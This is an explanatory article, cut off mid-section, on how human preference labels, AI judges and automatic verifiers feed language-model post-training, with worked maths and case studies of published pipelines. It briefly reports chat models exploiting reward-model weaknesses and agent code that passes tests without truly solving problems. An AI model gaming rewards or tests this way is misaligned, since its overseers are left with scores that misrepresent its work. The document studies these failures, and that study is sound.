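# The role of human preference data in AI training pipelines that run mostly on synthetic data

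## Human, AI and automatic training signals

Preference data in language model training are records of which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. The companies that make chat assistants first collected these judgments from people, because almost anyone could pick the better of two answers even though nobody could write a formula for a good one. Most of this training signal now comes from other models or automatic checks, but the companies still pay for human judgment. The signal is used in pipelines that run largely on synthetic data, which Lambert's course on the subject (*Lecture 7*) defines broadly as training data generated at least partly by another AI model.

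A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it is a poor assistant. Lambert (2026) illustrates this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by comparing how two models respond to the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained only to predict text, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

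Post-training is all the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, to make it useful and well behaved. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers word by word. Preference tuning follows, in which the model learns from whole responses what to produce and what to avoid. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, summarizes the three stages as teaching form, taste and judgment.

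The order is a recent convention. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace it from the 2022 recipe, which had no verifiable rewards, to the open recipes of 2024, which added them at the end. Verifiable rewards became central in 2025, and by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging them into one.

### A person compares two responses

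An annotator, often a contractor working from pages of instructions, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other attributes the color to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. Some interfaces also have the annotator rate how much better it is on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training.

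A preference label records only which of two responses was judged better. Both may be wrong, though Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such a pair. Comparisons also work best on text from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently, so a team may need new labels after its model has changed a lot. The method is still useful because people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves.

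No annotator can grade every response that a training run produces. Developers therefore train a stand-in, the reward model: a model that learns from preference data to give any response a score, which later training tries to raise. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response has a positive strength p, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of the total:

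P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network's raw output can be negative, so one writes each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then leaves

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing, and a score means nothing by itself. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all the pairs, the average of

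loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 82% of the time. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log(0.82), or 0.20, and the scores hardly change. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log(0.18), or 1.70, and the update to the scores is about four and a half times as large, in the opposite direction. One careless choice on an easy pair therefore changes the scores more than one careful choice does, though careful choices outnumber careless ones over many pairs.

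With the reward model in place, the chat model writes responses, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well, less a penalty for straying too far from where it started. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model on the chosen and rejected responses themselves; *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists it as the usual step after supervised fine-tuning.)

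Reducing a person's opinion to a single score loses a good deal of information. The score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the screen layout. The theoretical justification for using one number would be a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a person whose preferences are complete, consistent and stable in certain ways behaves as if maximising a single quantity. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that annotators meet essentially none of these conditions. Their preferences drift during the work, depend on how the question is framed and can even be circular.

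People also miss errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers tended to reward dense text and many references, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed factual errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), even experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors planted in those assessments.

### An AI judge compares them

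An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to evaluate another model's output. It receives the same prompt and two responses that a human rater would, plus an instruction about what to look for, which may come from written criteria such as a constitution or a rubric. Early systems compared the probabilities that the judge assigned to "A" and "B" as its next word. Current ones generate some reasoning and then a verdict. The result has the same form as a human label, so the reward model and later stages of training can stay the same. AI feedback is the general term for preferences, scores or critiques that a model gives in place of a person. Reinforcement learning on this feedback is called RLAIF, a name Anthropic introduced in its paper on Constitutional AI.

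LLM judges can miss improvements that come from user feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using cases where the right verdict was known. They had one model damage good answers in small ways, such as swapping cause and effect or dropping the condition from a database command so that it deletes every record. A second model then repaired each answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. Where only the repair made with the complaint fixed the fault, a competent judge should always prefer that repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it in 80.9% of cases when a small model made the repairs, but in only 54.6% when a larger, more fluent model made them.

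The same judge did worse on complaints from real conversations, at 54% and 34%. Those two figures are less reliable because a model also decided whether each repair had worked, and its decisions agreed only weakly with those of human checkers on the real conversations, though they agreed well on the damaged answers. A further test on the damaged answers suggests that judges fail here because they lack information that the user has. The larger repair model, acting as judge, was right 87.7% of the time on faults it could repair without the complaint and 72.2% of the time on faults it could repair only with the complaint. A user may have run the code or know what the question was for, while a judge that reads only the text has to guess at the result or the purpose.

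### A verifier checks the answer

Some responses can be checked for correctness automatically, without anyone's opinion. The check is called a verifier, and it can be a unit test for code, a proof checker or a comparison with a known answer. It takes a single response and usually returns a pass or a fail, so there is no second response to compare and no reward model to train. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of a coding model used only verifiers because every prompt they had allowed an unambiguous check, which let them avoid a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

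Training uses pass/fail results to update the model by comparing attempts at the same problem. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, the model might write eight solutions, of which two pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The algorithm shifts the model towards the successes in proportion to these differences. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A verifier can also produce preference data by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

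The weakness of an automatic signal is that it checks only what somebody thought to check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the consequences on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems graded by automated tests. Four maintainers of the projects concerned reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, without being told who or what had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The result is strong evidence that the tests miss such faults, but METR draws no conclusion about what the agents could have done with feedback, because they had a single attempt and no chance to respond to criticism.

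Tests also sometimes reject correct solutions. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, and such a test can reject a different solution that works equally well. When METR asked maintainers to review changes that had failed the tests, it found a wrongful rejection in only one of 27 problems, but people had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests.

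### Cost, noise and bias

Verifiers cover only the questions whose answers a program can check. The rest need people or AI judges, and AI judges are much cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about $1 to $10 or more in 2026, and one AI label less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $100,000 to $1 million or more from people, and under $1,000 from a model. AI labels also arrive the same day, whereas a data vendor typically delivers in weekly batches.

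Price alone cannot explain the shift to AI feedback, since models were cheap before anyone trusted them to provide it. Models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation were too unreliable to produce or supervise training data. According to Lambert, the ability to judge emerged with GPT-4-class models, which gave far more consistent scores. From then on, even research groups that could not afford annotators could run preference tuning, and AI feedback became the default.

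Labels can be consistent without being accurate. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noise here means errors that vary in direction from one label to the next, and bias means errors that keep going in the same direction.

Suppose that a short answer is correct and a longer one contains a mistake. If annotators work independently and each picks the short answer with probability 0.7, the majority of 11 annotators is wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost never. Now suppose that an AI judge is biased toward length and picks the longer answer in 90% of calls. The majority of 101 calls will almost certainly be wrong, because voting removes the random variation that led the judge to the correct answer in the other 10%.

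Reward models average preference labels across prompts instead of across annotators. Random labeling errors largely cancel because no feature of the text predicts them. If the labels consistently favor longer responses, however, the reward model learns that preference, and the chat model then learns to write longer responses.

Polling several AI judges also helps little if they share the same biases. *CARE* (2026) attributes correlated errors among AI judges to hidden factors that affect them all, such as verbosity or formality, which ordinary methods of pooling votes wrongly count as agreement. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the same point about short factual answers, where averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share. These biases are well documented. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026),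 AI judges rated detailed, comprehensive feedback on schoolwork more highly than the learners it was meant for did. In worked cases from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), an AI judge of mathematics was consistently more lenient than the expert graders, and in two cases it identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks.

The rule is right that human labels are noisy. When maintainers in METR's study reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68% of them again, though the changes were old and the reviewers lacked their usual tools. The rule is less accurate in saying that human labels have little bias. People, like AI judges, reward length, flattery and tidy formatting, and adding more annotators does not remove a preference they share, such as a liking for confident prose. The rule holds best as a comparison between human and AI labels,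 and in practice it means that measuring the direction of an AI judge's bias requires labels from another source. For that reason, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a human-labelled calibration set, a sample used to measure and correct the judge's errors, essential.

Academic studies have repeatedly found that models trained on AI preferences perform about as well as models trained on human preferences, yet the leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Both could be right, because many of the early successes came from tests of chat alone and AI judges now do much of the grading. If the judge that labels the training data and the judge that grades the trained model share a fault, the results will not show it. This leaves open which human judgments a model or a program can replace, and which only appear replaceable because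 the test shares the labeler's fault.

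## How published training pipelines mix the three signals

Technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show which human judgments developers have replaced. Many describe post-training stage by stage, covering where the prompts came from, who wrote the example answers (demonstrations), who compared responses, what rewarded the model during reinforcement learning, and what filtered the results. Developers stopped using people for some of these stages early on, but people still work on others, though often in a different role.

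### Recipes from 2024

Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds and collected fresh human comparisons in each. It trained a reward model on them, sampled many answers to each prompt from its best current model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as a demonstration. Direct preference optimisation on the comparisons followed. Models already wrote most of the demonstrations, then, while people decided through the reward model which ones survived. (Annotators could also edit the winning response.)

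NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, from the same year, needed far less human labour. NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-labelled examples, half of them demonstrations and half ratings of responses. Models generated over 98% of the data for supervised and preference tuning, and a reward model trained on the ratings picked the preferred response in many of the synthetic pairs.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) bought no human comparisons for Tülu 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored responses from a range of models, and Ai2 turned the scores into preference pairs. In the last training stage, verifiers rewarded correct mathematical answers and responses that followed precise instructions. Lambert estimates that the fine-tuning set had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), about fifty times as many tokens as Stanford's 2023 Alpaca set.

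### Verifiers take over the reasoning work

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was first trained on a few thousand long worked solutions that a model drafted and annotators cleaned up. The next stage was reinforcement learning, using simple rules to check the final answer and the format. The improved model then wrote most of a new fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. Only the final stage used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, for questions that no rule could check.

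Alibaba's Qwen3 used a similar pipeline a few months later. Its reasoning stage used only 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. A later, general stage covered more than twenty kinds of task, and one of its rewards came from a reward model Alibaba had trained on human preference data.

For writing and other open-ended work, Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 judge its own responses. Moonshot first trained the judge on open and in-house preference data, then had it compare pairs of responses against rubrics, and kept updating it with results from verifiable tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that Moonshot also used explicit success criteria when it generated the training data, so the same kind of written standard shaped both the examples and the reward.

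Preference pairs can be labeled without a judge. For many of the pairs used to train Ai2's Olmo 3, from late 2025, the developers took the chosen response from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen3 model, assuming that the large model's answer would usually be better.

### Nemotron 3 Nano, stage by stage

The supervised stage of training for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used more than 18 million samples. The chat prompts came from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of conversations that real people had with chatbots. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models wrote the answers, then played the user to extend each conversation. For formal mathematics, NVIDIA took 580,000 theorems that people had posted in online communities, had a model translate them into the proof language Lean, and generated 920,000 proofs that the Lean compiler accepted. Filtering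 left 300,000 examples.

The reinforcement learning tasks add up to about 350,000:

- 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science
- 121,000 mathematics problems
- 46,000 tests of precise instructions
- 22,000 programming problems
- 12,000 questions about long documents
- 9,000 exercises in producing correctly structured output
- 3,000 conversations with subtle instructions
- about 1,700 simulated office and banking tasks

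An AI judge scored only the long documents and the subtle instructions, about 4% of the total, and programs checked the rest. The pipeline relied on model opinion more than that figure suggests, because models had written many of the questions and their reference answers.

Human preferences entered through a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two responses in words before it scores them. NVIDIA started from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It trained the judge on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's open set of human comparisons, on a subset of votes by visitors to the Arena website, who compare responses from two models, and on synthetic safety data. The judge gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is). Its own reward in training is

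R = −10·F − |h₁ − H₁| − |h₂ − H₂| − |r − R*|,

where h₁, h₂ and r are the judge's scores and ranking, H₁, H₂ and R* are the labels, and F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels rate the responses 4 and 2 and rank the pair 2. A judge that answers 4, 3 and 3 is off by one on the second response and by one on the ranking, so it earns −2. A perfect match earns 0. This is the same arrangement as training with a verifier, with a recorded human opinion in the place of the known answer.

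The judge then compared responses on a scale that would have been impractical for human annotators. The chat model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and had the judge compare each with the next, which takes 16. With 128 prompts in a batch, one training step used 2,048 comparisons. At Lambert's lower estimate of $1 per human comparison, that step would have cost about $2,000 with human annotators.

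*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nano's preference dataset and the same kind of judge, but compares every pair of responses. NVIDIA argues that the generative judge generalises better than a Bradley-Terry reward model and so leaves the chat model fewer weaknesses to exploit. That would also keep old labels useful for longer as the chat model changes.

### Specialist teachers and bought tasks

By 2026 NVIDIA had moved from one long sequence of stages to a set of specialists. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still names a single Qwen3-based judge for its training on human feedback. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten separate teachers, among them one for software, one for search and one for chat, and merged their skills by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response. The teacher for that subject then reads it and computes how probable it would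 have found each token. The training signal at each token is

A = log p(teacher) − log p(student).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.40, A is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, A is about −1.61 and training makes it less likely. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas a verifier would give it one pass or fail for the whole response.

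People contributed little to Ultra's demonstrations. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wrote several candidate answers to each chat prompt, and NVIDIA's own judge model picked the best. NVIDIA staff wrote the strategies that a simulated user followed, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. NVIDIA machine-translated about 45,000 English safety examples into six languages and discarded those whose meaning changed when a model translated them back. Staff checked only the highest- and lowest-scoring translations by hand, to see whether the filter worked.

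Humans helped supply the harder prompts. Data vendors helped NVIDIA find search questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, and NVIDIA also used professional assignments from the company AfterQuery that require producing spreadsheets, reports and other files. Models then solved the tasks. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a general shift in which the main use of human data today, apart from comparisons, is to supply prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do.

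*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports training a finished NVIDIA model separately on five datasets written by experts working for Surge AI, a data company. Training on the software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of programming problems, from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on the tool-use data reduced the share of tasks in AutomationBench, a test of office work, in which the model never opened the inbox or the Slack messages from 74.3% to 41.2%. These results compare the model before and after the extra training, so they show that the expert tasks helped, but not whether tasks written by a model would have helped as much.

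Ultra's chat teacher was still trained on comparisons, through several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. NVIDIA found that larger chat models increasingly exploited the reward model's weaknesses, so it built a bigger judge on Ultra itself that could apply written principles on request. After each round, the developers used internal chat tests to find faults and gathered data to correct them. The teacher for instruction-following and factual accuracy also received preference-based training, to keep it from overfitting to the automatic checks and losing its general helpfulness.

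*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) continues this pattern with different suppliers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the mathematics and science solutions, DeepSeek V4 Pro the proofs, and GLM-5.2 the competitive programming solutions. Newer Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models updated the chat answers. For the chat specialist, now called the alignment teacher, NVIDIA added "newly collected preference data" but does not say how much or who supplied it. The judge compared every response with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward was the average of the judge's scores on separate rubrics.

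Based on the published settings, the alignment teacher handled roughly 27% of the prompts in the final merging, or about 15,400 of 56,300. Its share was 20% in the first stage, which ran for 30 steps of 512 prompts each, and 30% in the second, which ran for 40 steps of 1,024. Human preferences therefore have a substantial but indirect influence on the final merging, since people's labels trained the judge, the judge trained the teacher, and the teacher corrected the student.

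### DeepSeek-V4 judges itself

DeepSeek has gone further in removing people from the reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, and distilling more than ten teachers into the final model. Rules and test cases provide the reward for work that is easy to check. For everything else, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which gives a single score and requires a large annotation budget. Instead, the model being trained scores responses against rubrics, learning to judge and to answer at the same time.

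DeepSeek reports that this gives better performance with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It gives no count, so "minimal" could mean a few hundred labels or tens of thousands, which would support quite different conclusions about whether people are still needed. It also gives no comparison with a run that used more. The claim is plausible, since a model that can reason about a rubric needs fewer examples of what people like than a reward model that starts from nothing. But a judge that shares the writer's parameters probably shares some of its blind spots, so even a small number of outside labels may be important.

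| Model | Human signal | AI signal | Verifier signal | Disclosed amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Comparisons, edits | Sampled demonstrations | Tests on synthetic code | Six rounds |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Demonstrations, ratings | Most tuning data | Known answers for some pairs | About 20,000 human-labelled examples; over 98% synthetic |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Some prompts and demonstrations | GPT-4o preferences | Mathematics, instructions | About 1 million fine-tuning prompts |
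| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Edited starting examples | Demonstrations, reward models | Mathematics, code, format | About 800,000 fine-tuning examples |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Preference data for a reward model | Demonstrations, judges | Reasoning problems | 3,995 reasoning problems |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Preference data, rubrics | Self-judgment | Mathematics, code, tools | No count of human labels |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Some prompts | Pairs from large and small models | Mathematics, code, instructions | Datasets released |
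| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | HelpSteer3, Arena votes | Demonstrations, generative judge | About 96% of its verifier-stage tasks | Over 18 million samples; about 350,000 tasks |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | User prompts, vendor tasks | Demonstrations, judge, teachers | Code, search, tools | No count of human labels |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | "Minimal" annotations | Self-judgment on rubrics, teachers | Rules and test cases | Over ten teachers |
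| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | New preference data | Demonstrations, judge, teachers | Code, mathematics, vision | Alignment teacher: 20%, then 30% of prompts |

### What the closed companies disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much less about how they train their models, but the cards for their 2025 releases confirmed that people were involved. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 listed human feedback alongside Constitutional AI and mentioned paid contractors, OpenAI's for GPT-5 referred to data from human trainers, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 listed human preference data as part of the training data. None disclosed the number of comparisons, the ratio of human to AI labels, or which behaviours depended on each kind of label.

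Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data for the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. He adds that the competitive advantage of human data may lie less in the comparisons than in real users' prompts, or in what those users do after reading an answer. If so, counting labels would miss much of what companies get from people.

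### Human feedback that arrives through another model

Distillation, in the everyday sense, means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger one. It can bring human feedback into a pipeline whose developers collected none. Suppose that annotators at one company prefer answers that begin with the conclusion. The company's reward model learns this preference, and its chat model starts to write that way. A second company samples 100,000 answers from the chat model and uses them as demonstrations. Its model then begins with the conclusion too, although the company's data contains no record of anyone preferring this.

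Several published pipelines inherit human preferences indirectly, by training on text from a model that learned from human preference data. Olmo 3's chosen responses came from a large Qwen3 model, and Alibaba had used human preference data to train Qwen3. Nano's chat answers also came partly from Qwen3. A student can train on text from any other model, but correcting it token by token usually requires the teacher and student to use the same tokenizer. Lambert notes that this is part of why token-by-token correction does well within one company's family of models. The inheritance is easier to trace within a family, as with NVIDIA's alignment teacher.

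Synthetic data can also pass on a teacher model's unwanted traits. When NVIDIA audited the synthetic data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it found that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that favored particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA removed examples that matched patterns such as "our nation" or "our values". This kind of filter can catch slogans but not a general tendency to write long answers or agree with the user, because no particular phrase identifies those traits.

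Inheritance also has limits. The student is trained on the preferred answer, usually without the rejected one, so its data doesn't directly show why one was preferred. A teacher can also pass on judgments only about the kinds of situation its own training covered. For example, annotators who compared chat answers in 2023 weren't judging how an agent should behave three hours into a software task.

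A pipeline with no human comparisons is weak evidence that a model can do without human feedback, because its teacher may have been trained on human preferences. A proper test would need two teachers that differ only in whether they were trained on human preferences, and a student trained on each teacher's outputs. The Nemotron and DeepSeek reports contain no such experiment, so they don't establish how much of a student's good behaviour comes from the human preferences used to train its teacher.

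### Lambert's summary against the pipelines

Lambert argues in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that synthetic data has largely replaced human data for demonstrations, but that the picture is mixed for preferences. Lambert adds that evaluation uses AI judges to score cheaply, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct answers.

The pipelines support the judgment on demonstrations as a description of what developers do. From Llama 3 onwards, models wrote most of the answers, and by Nano almost all of them. Lambert's stronger claim, that models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, is harder to confirm because these reports don't compare the two. NVIDIA also has a reason to keep human work in training. It explains that supervised data is mostly synthetic and that too much of it can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Before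 the supervised stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it therefore added a period of training in which nearly two thirds of the tokens came from ordinary software projects: reported problems and the changes that fixed them, whole code repositories, edit histories and logs. Traces written by AI agents made up only 10%.

The preference signal is also mixed, but in most of the recent pipelines people's comparisons now train or correct a judge, which then produces the signal. Developers differ on how many comparisons they think the judge needs. Ai2 bought none and DeepSeek says it needs few, yet NVIDIA collected more in 2026, when it could have used any open model as a judge at almost no cost. That suggests the human labels still add something, though licensing may be part of the reason, since NVIDIA used only the Arena votes that allowed commercial use for Nano.

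Lambert's distinction between scoring a test and creating it is important for evaluation, because programs and models produce most of the scores in these reports, while people mostly supply the material that scoring depends on. Even on Arena-Hard, a benchmark meant to reflect what users prefer, NVIDIA used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade *Nemotron 3 Nano*. NVIDIA tested its Indian-language training partly on translations that people had verified. For an internal coding test, DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30. People also wrote the scoring rubrics for that test.

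Although DeepSeek cut human annotation to a minimum in training, it used human graders to evaluate the finished model on office work, because it found that automated metrics usually miss what makes an open-ended answer good. Annotators compared DeepSeek-V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese professional tasks without knowing which model had written which answer, and DeepSeek's model won or tied 63% of the time. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the result does not show which model is better.

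## Principles, rubrics and examples written by people

When a person writes down what a good answer contains, an AI judge can apply that standard to every answer the model produces, whereas comparing two answers gives the pipeline only one label. Developers call such material seed data, meaning a small set of human-made examples, principles or labels from which a pipeline generates much more. In Lambert's summary, human data seeds the initial progress and synthetic data then scales it up.

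### A few examples become thousands

The simplest seed is a worked example. *Self-Instruct* (Wang et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. People write a small pool of tasks, then developers show a model a few of them and have it write and answer a new one in the same style. A filter removes malformed tasks and near-copies, the rest join the pool, and the cycle repeats. Stanford used a simplified version to build the Alpaca dataset, expanding 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 examples, or about 300 for each original task.

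The people who write the seed tasks mostly influence which kinds of task the model practises and how answers are laid out. If none of the 175 seed tasks contains a false assumption, for instance, the generated set may contain very few that do. The seed writers have less control over the content of the answers, because the generating model produces it.

### A constitution

Written principles give people more control over the answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training. People write a constitution, and a model applies it in two stages.

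In the first stage, the model answers a prompt. The developers then draw a principle from the constitution and have the model use it to criticise and revise the answer. The model repeats this with further principles, revising its latest answer each time. Suppose someone asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the first answer explains how to get past the phone's lock. Given a principle about privacy, the model might criticise this answer as help with spying and write a revision that refuses to help. The developers keep only the prompt and the last revision, and fine-tune the model to give such answers straight away.

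In the second stage, a judge model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices then train a reward model.

Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles for the 2022 work. People had written about 42,000 of the prompts, and a model generated another 140,000. The judge labelled one pair of responses for each prompt, which produced about 183,000 comparisons. These covered only harmlessness, so Anthropic still used about 135,000 human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful. The judge's labels contained more information than the 16 principles because the judge already had a broad idea of harm from the human writing it was trained on. Each principle specified which part of that idea mattered.

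In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models that explains its values as well as stating them. Anthropic says Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data: material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The announcement gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's training signal comes from the constitution and how much from people's comparisons.

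### Rubrics and their arithmetic

A rubric applies the same idea to a single prompt. It lists criteria that a judge can answer with yes or no, each with a weight, and a negative weight marks a fault. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate the score as

score = Σ (weight × met) / Σ (positive weights),

where "met" is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The division makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

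The following rubric comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150. The last two columns show how an invented response that gives the right dose with little explanation scores.

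| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | 1 | −1 |

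The positive weights add up to 22, so the response scores 15/22, or 0.68. A mention of the risk would have raised the score to 0.73, while leaving out the dose would have lowered it to 0.45. The weights therefore treat a missing dose as five times as serious as a missing warning. GPT-4o made that medical judgment when it wrote the rubric from the reference answer. (For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with four standard weights and reworded faults as things to avoid, so that a response earned credit for avoiding them.)

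Training then works much as it does with a verifier, except that the judge's scores replace passes and fails. Gunjal and colleagues' medical set has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, so checking every criterion separately would take about 2.4 million yes-or-no judgments in one pass through the set. Their best results came from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher than models trained with a judge that had no rubric.

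A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well because it missed what each question needed. A person or a model therefore has to write a new rubric for every prompt, whereas people write a constitution once. Rezaei and colleagues' expert set has 33,554 human-written criteria for 1,864 training prompts, or about 18 per prompt. Applying the criteria costs very little by comparison. In *Autorubric* (2026), running the judge for 50 training steps on prompts with expert-curated criteria cost about $12.

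### Getting criteria from less expert work

Developers can extract criteria from comparisons they already have. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and has it write criteria that explain the difference. Some are hard rules taken from the prompt, and others are broader principles. In an example that Lambert reprints, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts. One hard rule requires the response to name exactly five, and one principle calls for language that stimulates curiosity. The model then judges the pair using the rubric, and *OpenRubrics* keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the recorded preference.

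A judge trained on the results averaged 70.1% on tests of reward models, compared with 61.7% for the best other judge of similar size. However, only some of the underlying preferences came from people. UltraFeedback, one of the main sources, consists of AI preferences, and reward models ranked the science and medical answers.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded sample rewrites 0, 1 or 2 and explained why, and the developers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before using a judge that applied these criteria, they checked its scores against the experts' grades. Training covered about 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so about 100 expert grades helped to score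 about 630,000 rewrites.

The rubric, combined with an automatic measure of the search results, improved retrieval by up to 6% over pass/fail rewards. Much of the benefit may come from finer scoring. To learn, the model needs the rewrites of a question to receive different scores, which happened in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% with a pass/fail reward. The comparison doesn't show whether criteria written by a model would have done as well.

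Experts play no required part in the method of Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*. A model drafts five rubrics, and a judge applies them to sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. Each criterion receives a value

e = pass rate of the strong model − pass rate of the weak model.

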